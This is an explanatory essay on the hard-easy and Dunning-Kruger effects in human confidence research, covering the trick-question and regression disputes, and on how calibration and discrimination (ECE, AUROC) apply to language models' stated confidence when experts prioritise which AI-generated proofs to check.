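# The hard-easy effect, the Dunning-Kruger effect and the confidence of AI systems

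## Confidence, accuracy and the two human findings

The hard-easy effect and the Dunning-Kruger effect are findings from psychology about how well people judge their own accuracy. The hard-easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. Psychologists have argued over both for decades, partly because the way researchers pick questions and score answers can produce some of the pattern. Since 2022 researchers have looked for the same patterns in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can report a confidence level along with an answer.

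The interest is partly practical, because models now take on work harder than the tasks on which their developers trained and tested them, and few people can check it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. A day later it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke the argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that another 14 proofs needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. They say 42% of the manuscripts have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician has to check the rest. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that correctness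 is also hard to establish without expert review for an earlier set of ten research-level problems.

Suppose the experts have time to read only a tenth of such a pile. They could have the model estimate the probability that each result is right, then start with the ones it is least confident about. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) suggest that people could check only the outputs that the system reports as unreliable. Whether this works depends on two easily confused properties of the model's confidence.

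### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is the probability a person or model gives that an answer is right. Calibration is how closely each level of stated confidence matches the share of answers at that level that are right. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists also call it metacognitive sensitivity, where metacognition means a person's judgment of their own thinking.

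The table shows three invented models that give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, with different stated confidence.

| Answer | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | wrong | 90% | 99% | 60% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
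| 7 | wrong | 70% | 99% | 60% |
| 8 | right | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 50% | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 50% | 99% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | | 72% | 99.6% | 60% |
| Overconfidence score | | +12 points | +39.6 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | | 12 points | 39.6 points | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The overconfidence score is mean stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. Model A's stated confidence averages 72% and it answers 60% of questions correctly, so its score is +12 percentage points. A negative score indicates underconfidence.

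Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the total. Model A has three bins. At 90% it gets three of four right, a gap of 15 points; at 70%, two of three, a gap of 3.3; at 50%, one of three, a gap of 16.7. Weighting these by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives 12 points.

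That matches Model A's overconfidence score only because the errors in every bin are in the same direction. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 60% confidence and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half with 90% confidence and gets 70% right. Its overconfidence score is zero, but its ECE is 20 points. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures. It also uses a separate bin for answers with exactly 100% confidence, so that claims of certainty are not grouped with confidence levels in the nineties.

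AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often you would win a bet that the right answer has the higher confidence. Model A has 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in seven, which gives 16.5 out of 24, or 0.69. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* how the curve is drawn. A researcher moves a cut-off between low and high confidence along the scale and, at each step, plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it.

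Model B, an example from Servajean and Servajean, puts 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one, so its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is very poor. Model C is the reverse case. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model like this, which always reports its own overall accuracy as its confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

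Suppose an expert has time to check four of the ten answers and starts with the lowest confidence. With Model B, the expert catches all four errors. With Model A, the expert catches about 2.3 errors on average, and with Model C 1.6, the same as when choosing answers at random. But if the expert instead checks only answers with confidence below 95%, all of Model B's errors go unchecked. So choosing a fixed number of answers to check requires discrimination, and deciding whether to check an answer at all requires calibration as well.

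Researchers disagree about which of the two to report, apparently mostly because of this difference in use. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even when the order is informative. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC, and considers ranking less useful in deployment. Ranking matters more for the mathematicians with their pile of manuscripts.

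Real models rank their answers much less accurately than Model B. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUROC values for factual questions, which cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers means losing 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%.

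Some evidence also suggests that the ranking can fail where it would be most useful. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a program passes a small model's least confident outputs to a larger model, on a fixed budget. On two benchmarks, Belebele (reading comprehension) and SIB-200 (topic classification), the small model's errors fell clearly as confidence rose. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of academic questions, errors stayed frequent and fairly even across the whole range of confidence. However, a low AUROC on hard material does not necessarily mean that self-judgment has got worse. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person looks better at judging their own answers on an easy task than on a hard one. Psychologists correct for this with the M-ratio, which divides the ability implied by the confidence ratings (meta-d-prime) by ability at the task itself (d-prime).

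### Comparing questions and comparing people

In its simplest form, the hard-easy effect means that overconfidence scores rise as sets of questions get harder and are negative on easy sets. Suppose the same people take an easy quiz and a hard one. On the easy quiz they get 90% right with a mean confidence of 83%, an overconfidence score of −7 points. On the hard quiz they get 55% right with a mean confidence of 70%, a score of +15. Accuracy drops by 35 points but confidence by only 13. Michael and colleagues trace the finding to experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1977.

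The Dunning-Kruger effect, which Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999, is that the people who do worst on a test overestimate their performance the most. Researchers give everyone the same test, sort them by score and ask how they think they did, usually as a percentile rank, which is the percentage of other people they believe they beat. Someone at the 10th percentile who guesses the 50th has overestimated by 40 points. Kruger and Dunning also made the stronger claim that lack of skill causes the misjudgment, because a person needs much the same skill to recognise a good answer as to produce one.

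Studies of the hard-easy effect typically use a confidence rating for each answer, while studies of the Dunning-Kruger effect typically use one estimate for the whole test. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* notes that either can show calibration. For example, a participant who correctly believes they got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right is calibrated. To estimate their rank, people must also judge how others did. Psychologists call it overplacement when people wrongly think they are better than others, and overestimation when they think they did better than they did. A harder test lowers scores, but the average percentile rank stays at about 50. People can therefore overestimate their score on a hard test without overrating their place in the group.

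Michael and colleagues distinguish overestimation from overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one knows the truth. In their example, a student is convinced she failed an exam that she in fact passed. She underestimated her result, but was too certain of that estimate. A confidence rating for each answer cannot capture this distinction, because when the only question is "how sure are you that this answer is right?", being too sure is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right.

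The hard-easy effect is the closer parallel for an expert choosing among one model's outputs, because it concerns the same respondent as the work gets harder. The natural machine version of the Dunning-Kruger effect compares several models on the same tasks. A finding that weak models overrate themselves more than strong ones might help someone decide which model to use, but not which of a model's proofs to read first.

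### Regression to the mean

Much of the criticism of both findings starts from regression to the mean, the tendency of cases that are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it. Yu and Chen (2015) give the standard illustration in *The need to control for regression to the mean*. If a large group of students takes a test twice, the top 10% on the first test will probably do worse on average on the second, while the bottom 10% will probably do better. This happens because each score depends on both skill and luck, and the luck from the first test does not carry over to the second.

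Suppose 900 students take two tests of the same ability. A third of them have an ability worth 50 points, a third 60 and a third 70. On each test, luck adds 10 points, subtracts 10 or does nothing, equally often and independently of the other test. The 100 students who score 40 on the first test are all 50-point students who had bad luck, and they average 50 on the second. The 100 who score 80 on the first test drop to an average of 70. Both averages change even though no student's ability has changed.

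When two measures have the same mean and spread, as these do, and a straight line describes the relation between them, the expected second score is

mean + r × (first score − mean)

where r is the correlation between the two. Here the mean is 60 and r is 0.5, so a first score of 40 gives 60 + 0.5 × (−20) = 50. The weaker the correlation, the further the extreme cases move back.

Suppose each student estimates their first score instead of taking the second test, and the estimates are exactly as noisy as the second test was. The bottom 100 students, who scored 40, estimate 50 on average, so they overrate themselves by 10 points. The top 100 underrate themselves by 10. This looks like a Dunning-Kruger effect, yet every student's estimate is an equally good and unbiased guide to their ability. The same arithmetic can produce something that looks like a hard-easy effect when it is applied to sets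 of questions instead of students.

Researchers disagree about how much of the human data this explains. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) write in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that even statistically sophisticated researchers overestimate how well they understand linear regression, which may partly explain why the dispute has lasted.

### What an analogy from people to machines could supply

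If people's confidence changes too little as questions get harder, a model's might too, and an expert should then distrust its high confidence most on the hardest material. This prediction could be useful even if nobody knows why it holds, but it needs testing on models before anyone relies on it.

Michael and colleagues think the simplest account of the human hard-easy effect is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and they reason that a model whose confidence is noisy in the same way should show the same pattern. Other accounts attribute human overconfidence to motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself, and there is less reason to expect those to apply to models. Models may also have sources of overconfidence that people lack. Developers train many models on human ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer an assured tone, that training may raise stated confidence.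 But a uniform increase would raise the overconfidence score on easy and hard questions alike, so it would not by itself explain why the score changes with difficulty. Finding the human pattern in a model is therefore weak evidence for any one cause.

Researchers can also use the psychology as a warning about measurement, and this use assumes the least about what models are like. Servajean and Servajean borrow methods from psychology because the usual scores for discrimination mix up how good a model is at the task with how good it is at judging its own answers. They don't claim that models really monitor themselves. The warning about regression to the mean applies to models just as directly. A researcher who sorts models by their scores on a short test, and then subtracts those same scores from the models' confidence, can expect the lowest group to look too confident partly because some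 of its members were unlucky.

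## The hard-easy effect and the dispute over trick questions (1977 to 1992)

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the experiments that made the hard-easy effect well known, in a paper called *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* In each experiment, people chose between two answers and then gave the probability that their choice was right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Psychologists already had evidence that people were generally overconfident on questions like these. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise this evidence, reporting that people were right only about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident, and wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed to be certain. The 1977 paper linked this overconfidence to the difficulty of the questions.

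### Confidence from chance level upwards

Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They got 53% right, barely better than chance, but their mean stated confidence was 68%, according to Plous in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. In the other, people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They got 47% right with a mean confidence of 65%. They were therefore overconfident by 15 points on the drawings and 18 points on the stocks. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review that describes the experiments before their publication, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) saw no evidence of calibration on either task.

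A little knowledge greatly improved both accuracy and calibration. Two groups studied ten samples of handwriting, but only one group's samples were labeled as European or American. Both groups then judged the origin of ten other samples. The group that had studied labeled samples got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the other group, which got 51% right.

With general-knowledge questions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff sorted both the people and the questions by success rate. The people who knew most were substantially underconfident on the easiest questions, and those who knew least were substantially overconfident on the hardest. Dividing one long test afterwards might have produced this pattern artificially, so they built two separate 50-question tests from items they had used before. They gave the hard test to 48 new people and the easy one to another 45, and the results were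 essentially the same as before. Because the questions came from earlier tests, lucky or unlucky guesses by the new groups could not have affected which ones counted as hard.

People were less confident when questions were harder, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, mean confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

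People who know more seem to be better calibrated on hard questions only because they get more of them right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set and were no better calibrated in their own field. On questions of matched difficulty, graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than the researchers' usual volunteers.

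The point where overconfidence turns into underconfidence became important later. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put it at about 75% correct in the 1977 data. In Plous's account of the same work, the gap between confidence and accuracy is smallest when accuracy is around 80%.

### Biased search and cut-offs that stay put

Koriat and colleagues proposed that people first choose an answer and then search their memory mainly for reasons that support it, which raises their confidence. To test this, the researchers had people write down a reason for their answer, a reason against it, or one of each before rating their confidence. If people normally look only for support, writing a supporting reason should change nothing, but writing an opposing one should reduce overconfidence.

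Overconfidence fell by only 2 points when people wrote an opposing reason and by 1 point when they wrote both a supporting and an opposing reason. Neither drop was statistically significant. These figures come from *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991) by Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, who were critics of the idea. They add that a 1982 replication found no effect of opposing reasons.

Biased search also doesn't explain why people are underconfident on easy questions, though it could make them overconfident in general. Juslin and colleagues ask whether people are supposed to switch from looking for support to looking for counterevidence once they get more than 75% right.

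Ferrell and McGoey (1980) proposed an explanation for both overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. They used signal detection theory, which treats a judgment as a noisy impression that a person compares with a cut-off. In their model, the impression is how strongly the evidence seems to favour one answer over the other, and cut-offs divide its range into levels of confidence. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, lists poor placement of these cut-offs among the main explanations of the effect.

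Suppose the noise in the impression follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. On an easy set of questions, the impression favours the right answer by 1.5 units on average, so 93% of answers are right. On a hard set, it favours the right answer by only 0.25 units on average, so 60% are right. Suppose also that a person says "90%" whenever the impression favours either answer by more than one unit. They say this for about 70% of their answers on the easy set, and 99% of those are right. On the hard set they say it for 33%, and only 68% of those are right. The person says "90%" less often on hard questions, as people in the experiments did, but that figure is too low for the easy set and far too high for the hard one.

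To stay calibrated, this person would have to demand a much stronger impression on the hard set. But without feedback, it isn't obvious how they would know whether a set was easy or hard. An experiment by Arkes and colleagues, which Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. When people learned how well they had done on a first group of questions, the difficulty of those questions affected their confidence on the next group.

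### How a good cue fails on chosen questions

Both explanations put the fault in the person, but Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that much of it lay in the questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues had warned in 1976 that a short test might by accident contain too many "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. They recommended using a large number of items, which helps if the deceptive ones get in by chance, but not if test writers prefer them.

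The argument starts from how people answer a question when they don't know the answer. For example, a person might be asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If they remember both populations, they can compare them and be certain. Otherwise, they look for a cue, a fact that tends to go with size, such as whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German football league. Gigerenzer and colleagues checked every pair of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which only one city had a team. The city with the team was larger in 91% of the pairs.

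In their theory, people try cues roughly in order of reliability and stop at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. That cue determines both their answer and their confidence. A person who has learned from experience how reliable the football cue is will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident. If no cue applies, the person guesses and reports 50% confidence.

Suppose there are 100 pairs for which the football cue applies, and it gives the right answer for 91 of them. A person who relies on it and is 91% confident each time is perfectly calibrated over all 100 pairs. But a quiz writer who wants interesting questions keeps the nine exceptions and adds only nine pairs for which the cue is right. With the same knowledge and reasoning, the person is still 91% confident each time but now gets half of the answers right, an overconfidence score of +41 points.

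Items that a test writer picks in this way are called selected items. Representative items are drawn at random from a defined domain, such as all pairs of large German cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is further north. Almost everyone gets this wrong, so it is more likely to appear in a quiz than the easier question about Berlin and Rome. They found no earlier study of confidence in general knowledge that had used representative items. The same concern applies to AI benchmarks whose makers keep the questions that existing models fail.

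This would also produce a hard-easy effect. Test writers make a set hard partly by including more exceptions, which lowers accuracy but not confidence. If they choose easy questions, they leave out exceptions that people's confidence allows for, so people look underconfident. The separate hard and easy tests of 1977 don't avoid this problem, because the experimenters built them from questions of known difficulty. Testing new participants rules out luck in the answers, but the same exceptions will mislead them too.

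### The German cities experiments

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and made questions from all 300 pairs. They also took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets and, after every 50 questions, estimated how many they had got right. In a second experiment, 97 other students answered the general-knowledge questions and 210 pairs from a new random sample of 21 cities.

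| Experiment | Questions | Correct | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence score | Students' estimate of their total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points | about 51% |
| 1 | Representative | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points | about 53% |
| 2 | Selected | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 points | 52.0% |
| 2 | Representative | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 points | 63.5% |

The same people who showed substantial overconfidence on the selected questions showed almost none on the representative ones. Warnings and rewards had failed to reduce overconfidence in earlier studies, and they failed here too. Half of the students in the first experiment received a warning that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, which made no difference. Half could win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance, which if anything made them more confident.

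Students can be miscalibrated and still score near zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the first experiment, they were too sure at the top of the scale and not sure enough at the bottom. When they were 100% confident about a pair of cities, for example, they were right 90.8% of the time. The remaining +2.8 points in the second experiment may be more than noise. Among the students who could use the whole scale from 0% to 100%, the score was +3.7, about three times its standard error.

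The two sets also differed in subject matter. To test whether this mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues matched each of the 50 general-knowledge questions with a city question of equal difficulty. The students were as overconfident on these city questions as on the general-knowledge ones, so the topic was not the cause. But the matched city questions were both hard and selected for being hard, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of selection.

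### People's estimates of their total score

Gigerenzer and colleagues considered the result in the last column of the table a new phenomenon. On the selected questions, students whose confidence in single answers was 14 or 15 points too high estimated their total score to within a few points. In the first experiment, they were off by about one answer in 50. If people overrated their knowledge because they needed to feel clever, they should have overrated their total score too.

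The proposed reason is that people judge a single answer about cities from what they know about cities, but estimate their total number of correct answers from what they know about quizzes, including that quizzes contain trick questions. The students seem to have been aware of the difference. In the second experiment, 67 of them estimated that some of their "100% confident" answers were wrong. When the experimenters pointed out the contradiction, most explained that they had been certain of each answer but knew that some would turn out wrong and had no idea which.

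People were not consistently good at estimating their total score. On the representative questions, they underestimated it by about 18 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. In the first experiment, their estimates were close to half for both sets, although their accuracy differed by 19 points. Their good estimates on the selected questions may therefore be partly luck, since someone who expects to get about half of any quiz right will look well calibrated whenever they do. The second experiment is better evidence that people are somewhat sensitive to difficulty, because their estimates were 11.5 points higher for the representative questions.

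Gigerenzer and colleagues expected the underestimation, since people who are used to quizzes would not know that these questions were drawn at random. The gap between confidence and estimated totals also shrank when students made an estimate after every two questions instead of every 50, falling from 18.9 points to 6.9 on the selected set. With only two answers, people can remember how confident they were in each and use that to estimate their total.

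### Were the representative questions just easier?

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky were not convinced, and in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2012, first published in 1992) they argued that people are overconfident because they attend too much to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. Strength is how strikingly the evidence points one way, and weight is how reliable it is, which depends on things like sample size.

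Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Three heads in three spins make it 77% likely that the coin favors heads. Ten heads in 17 spins give the same probability, because it depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is three in both cases. But three out of three looks much more impressive, so someone who judges by the proportion of heads will be overconfident after the short run and underconfident after the long one. Likewise, on a hard question people may have a vivid impression that predicts very little, and they don't discount it enough. On an easy question the impression may be modest but reliable.

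On this view, it doesn't matter much who picked the questions. In the first German experiment, students got 53% of the selected questions right and 72% of the representative ones. The 1977 results suggest that overconfidence should be strong at 53%, where the children's drawings had given +15 points, and slight at 72%, which is close to the crossover. The representative questions might have been too easy to reveal any overconfidence.

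To test this, Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of US states at random and asked people to compare them. People were right 68% of the time about which state had more inhabitants, 51% about which had the higher turnout in a presidential election, and 50% about which had the higher high-school graduation rate. They were overconfident on the two hard topics even though the pairs had not been picked to be tricky, so random sampling alone does not eliminate overconfidence.

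Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory can accommodate this result because it predicts good calibration only in domains that people know from experience. They listed poor knowledge of how reliable the cues are as a separate cause of overconfidence. Most people have some sense of which states are large, but far fewer can have learned which facts about a state go with high turnout, so participants may have relied on plausible but worthless cues. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers can establish in advance which domains people know well, they can attribute any overconfidence on randomly chosen questions to unfamiliarity.

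Some earlier evidence had already suggested that difficulty was not the whole explanation. Ronis and Yates (1987) found that people were less overconfident when predicting basketball games than when answering general-knowledge questions, even though the predictions were harder. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that nobody can select a game for its surprising result before it is played. The same reasoning may help explain a result in the 1976 review that puzzled Lichtenstein and colleagues. Israeli students had given remarkably well-calibrated probabilities for events that might happen on President Nixon's trips to China and Russia.

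Keren (1988) had found something similar when people identified letters shown briefly on a screen. They got 63.5% right with short exposures and 77.2% with long ones, and the overconfidence score was not significantly different from zero in either case. But Keren also found considerable underconfidence on an easy task, spotting a large gap in a ring. Gigerenzer and colleagues admit that their theory can't account for this underconfidence, which a plain effect of difficulty would explain. All of these comparisons involve perception or sport, where people may judge themselves differently than they do on quiz questions.

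The German experiments could not settle the matter because each compared only two sets of questions, one selected and hard, the other representative and easier. Either selection or difficulty could therefore explain the whole gap in overconfidence. The American topics were all representative, which rules out selection as an explanation for differences among them, but two had almost the same accuracy, so in effect they also compare only two levels of accuracy, chance and 68%. When accuracy is at chance, people who answer on a scale from 50% to 100% cannot be underconfident, and any mean confidence above 50% counts as overconfidence.

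Resolving the dispute required comparing many sets of selected and representative questions at the same level of difficulty, as Juslin and colleagues did in their 2000 review of 130 samples. If selected questions produce more overconfidence than equally hard representative ones, the choice of questions matters apart from their difficulty. But that would not show that people who fall for the selected questions reason badly. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* argues generally that rational people can often be expected to be miscalibrated, so before judging people's reasoning, researchers have to work out how much miscalibration a rational person would show on the same test.

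## How noise and test scoring produce a hard-easy effect (1994 to 2009)

While some psychologists argued about trick questions, others examined how sorting and scoring the answers affects the results. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, started from two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. In studies of how people revise their opinions as evidence comes in, researchers took events with a known probability and looked at the probabilities people gave for them, which seemed too cautious. In calibration research, they took all the answers given with, say, 90% confidence and counted how many were right, and people seemed overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could give either result, depending on how they analysed it.

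### One set of forecasts, sorted two ways

In an invented example, a forecaster judges 900 events, of which 300 have a 10% chance of happening, 300 a 50% chance and 300 a 90% chance. The forecaster judges each chance correctly but reports it with a random error. The error lowers the report by 40 points a third of the time, raises it by 40 points a third of the time, and is zero otherwise. The scale runs only from 10% to 90%, so a report that would fall below 10% is recorded as 10%, and one that would rise above 90% is recorded as 90%.

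| True chance | Forecast 10% | Forecast 50% | Forecast 90% | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 events | 100 | 0 | 23% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 100 | 200 | 77% |
| Share that happen | 23% | 50% | 77% | |

Events with a 90% chance get an average forecast of 77%, which makes the forecaster look too cautious. But when the forecast is 90%, the event happens only 77% of the time, which makes the same forecaster look overconfident. Erev and colleagues produced both effects with a similar but more general model, in which random error alters people's true judgments before they report them.

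Someone who has to act on the forecasts sees only the reported number. When it is 90%, they should expect the event 77% of the time, whatever causes the gap. So even though noise can make overconfidence poor evidence about how people think, overconfidence can still be a problem for anyone who relies on their reports.

The hard-easy effect also depends on how researchers sort the data. They usually group tests, topics or people by accuracy and compare the groups' overconfidence scores. In 2000, Juslin and colleagues examined how much of the effect could come from the ends of the confidence scale, the way researchers calculate the score, and regression.

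### Errors at the ends of the scale

On a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, people who get half of a test right can't be underconfident, and people who get everything right can't be overconfident. So if a researcher plots overconfidence scores against accuracy, a straight line fitted across this whole range must be flat or slope downwards.

The line's slope depends on how people use the scale. If they are perfectly calibrated and report their confidence without error, the line is flat. If they spread their ratings evenly over the scale no matter how hard the test is, their mean confidence is always 75%. The score then falls by one point for each point that accuracy rises, a slope of −1, and changes sign at 75% correct, as it did in the 1977 data.

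Random error alone gives something in between. Someone who is privately 100% sure can only err by reporting less confidence, and someone who is guessing can only err by reporting more, which is called the scale-end effect. Juslin and colleagues estimated the error from almost 40,000 responses collected in their laboratory at Uppsala, using a model in which people's private probabilities are correct. Its standard deviation was about 14 percentage points (a variance of 0.02).

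On a test where everyone is guessing, half of the errors are downward and have no effect, because the report stays at 50%. The other half raise the report. If the errors follow a bell curve, the increase averaged over all of them is about 0.4 standard deviations, or nearly 6 points. The model predicts an overconfidence score of +6 points at 50% correct and −6 at 100% correct, with a slope of −0.22. So people with perfect private judgment would show a hard-easy effect, though a smaller one than experiments usually find.

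### The same luck on both sides of the sum

The overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so a researcher who plots it against accuracy uses the same accuracy measurement twice. Any luck in that measurement affects the two numbers in opposite directions, a problem called linear dependency. Juslin and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional example whose four rows could be four people, topics or tests.

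| Row | True mean confidence | True accuracy | Luck | Measured accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | +5 points | 80% | −5 points |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | −5 points | 70% | +5 points |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | +5 points | 80% | −5 points |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | −5 points | 70% | +5 points |

Accuracy and the overconfidence score have a correlation of exactly −1 and a slope of −1, even though nobody in the table is miscalibrated and no row is really harder than another. Real data also contain measurement error in confidence, which weakens the correlation, but it stays negative as long as the errors in the two measures are independent.

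Accuracy is usually the noisier of the two measures. Each answer counts as either 0 or 1, so on a 50-question test with a true accuracy of 75%, luck typically moves the result by about 6 percentage points. The choice of questions adds more error, since a test can contain unusually many trick questions by chance.

Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, wanted to separate psychological effects from the statistical ones that are inevitable when judgment is imperfect. To deal with linear dependency, they split the questions into two sets, using one to measure difficulty and the other to calculate the overconfidence score. Good luck on the first set then doesn't affect the score from the second. They applied this method to eight topics and, according to Juslin and colleagues, no longer found a significant hard-easy effect.

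The separate hard and easy tests from 1977 had a similar safeguard, so linear dependency can't explain their result, but scale-end effects and trick questions still could.

### Regression that a longer test would not remove

Juslin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regression to the mean. Measurement regression comes from noise in the ratings and scores, including the errors already described. Population regression would remain even if researchers measured everything exactly.

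If people answered thousands of questions on each of 20 topics, luck would no longer matter. Their average confidence and average accuracy would still not match perfectly across topics, because people can't always tell where their knowledge is reliable. If confidence and accuracy vary about equally across topics, people will tend to be too confident on the topics with the lowest accuracy and not confident enough on those with the highest, and asking more questions won't change this.

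Juslin and colleagues concede that this is "a more genuine effect" than the others, since it is robust and would replicate, but they doubt that it shows a bias in how people process information. Imperfect correlation can come from noise in memory or from the way facts happen to go together in the world, and regression mixes these influences, making them hard to separate. Still, if people are reliably too confident on the topics they know least about, the hard-easy effect is partly a fact about people and topics, even if no particular mental error causes it.

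### What remained in 130 samples

To measure the effect, Juslin and colleagues gathered the studies available to them in June 1998 that used two-choice general-knowledge questions and a 50–100% confidence scale. They counted a set of questions as representative only if the study described random sampling from a defined domain. They counted all other sets as selected, though some may have been close to random, which would understate the difference between the two groups.

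| | 95 selected samples | 35 representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | +9 points | +1 point |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 points | 3 points |

Confidence was the same in both groups and only accuracy differed, as one would expect if people's confidence reflects how well their cues work across a whole domain. The typical score for representative questions was only 3 points from zero, so their near-zero average was not just the result of large positive and negative scores cancelling out.

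Griffin and Tversky had objected that representative questions were just easier, and on average they were. Juslin and colleagues therefore took the 12 representative samples with less than 70% correct and matched them with 29 selected samples of the same accuracy. Both groups averaged 65% correct. The overconfidence score was +10 points for the selected questions and +5 for the representative ones, each with a margin of 2 points, so the choice of questions affects overconfidence even when difficulty is the same.

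Griffin and Tversky were still partly right, because random sampling removed only half of the overconfidence on hard questions. Judging by the slope of −0.22, the scale-end effect would account for about 2 of the remaining 5 points. The other 3 points could come from linear dependency, population regression or a real bias, and 12 samples are too few to separate these explanations.

Juslin and colleagues then tried to remove the scale-end effect and linear dependency from the 17 representative samples collected in their own laboratory.

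| Data | Slope of overconfidence on accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| All selected samples | −0.72 | ±0.10 |
| All representative samples | −0.53 | ±0.15 |
| Uppsala representative samples | −0.63 | ±0.31 |
| Corrected for scale-end effects | −0.41 | ±0.31 |
| Corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 | ±0.27 |
| Corrected for both | −0.20 | ±0.27 |

After both corrections, predicted overconfidence was +3 points on a test with 50% correct and −6 points on a test with 100% correct. Accuracy explained 6% of the variation in overconfidence, down from 51%. Juslin and colleagues describe the hard-easy effect as nearly eliminated.

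That is a little too strong. The interval around the final slope runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one almost as large as the uncorrected slope for all 35 representative samples. The interval may also be too narrow, because each of the 17 samples counts twice in the last two rows, once with each half of its questions as the measure of difficulty, and the two results from a sample are not independent.

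Splitting the questions also makes the measure of difficulty less precise, and noise in the variable used for sorting flattens the slope. If only 70% of the variation in half-test accuracy is real, for example, a true slope of −0.30 will come out as −0.21. Juslin and colleagues urge caution because every correction rests on assumptions and the mistakes can accumulate. Their better-supported point is that either correction alone removed about a third of the slope, and almost nobody before them had made even one.

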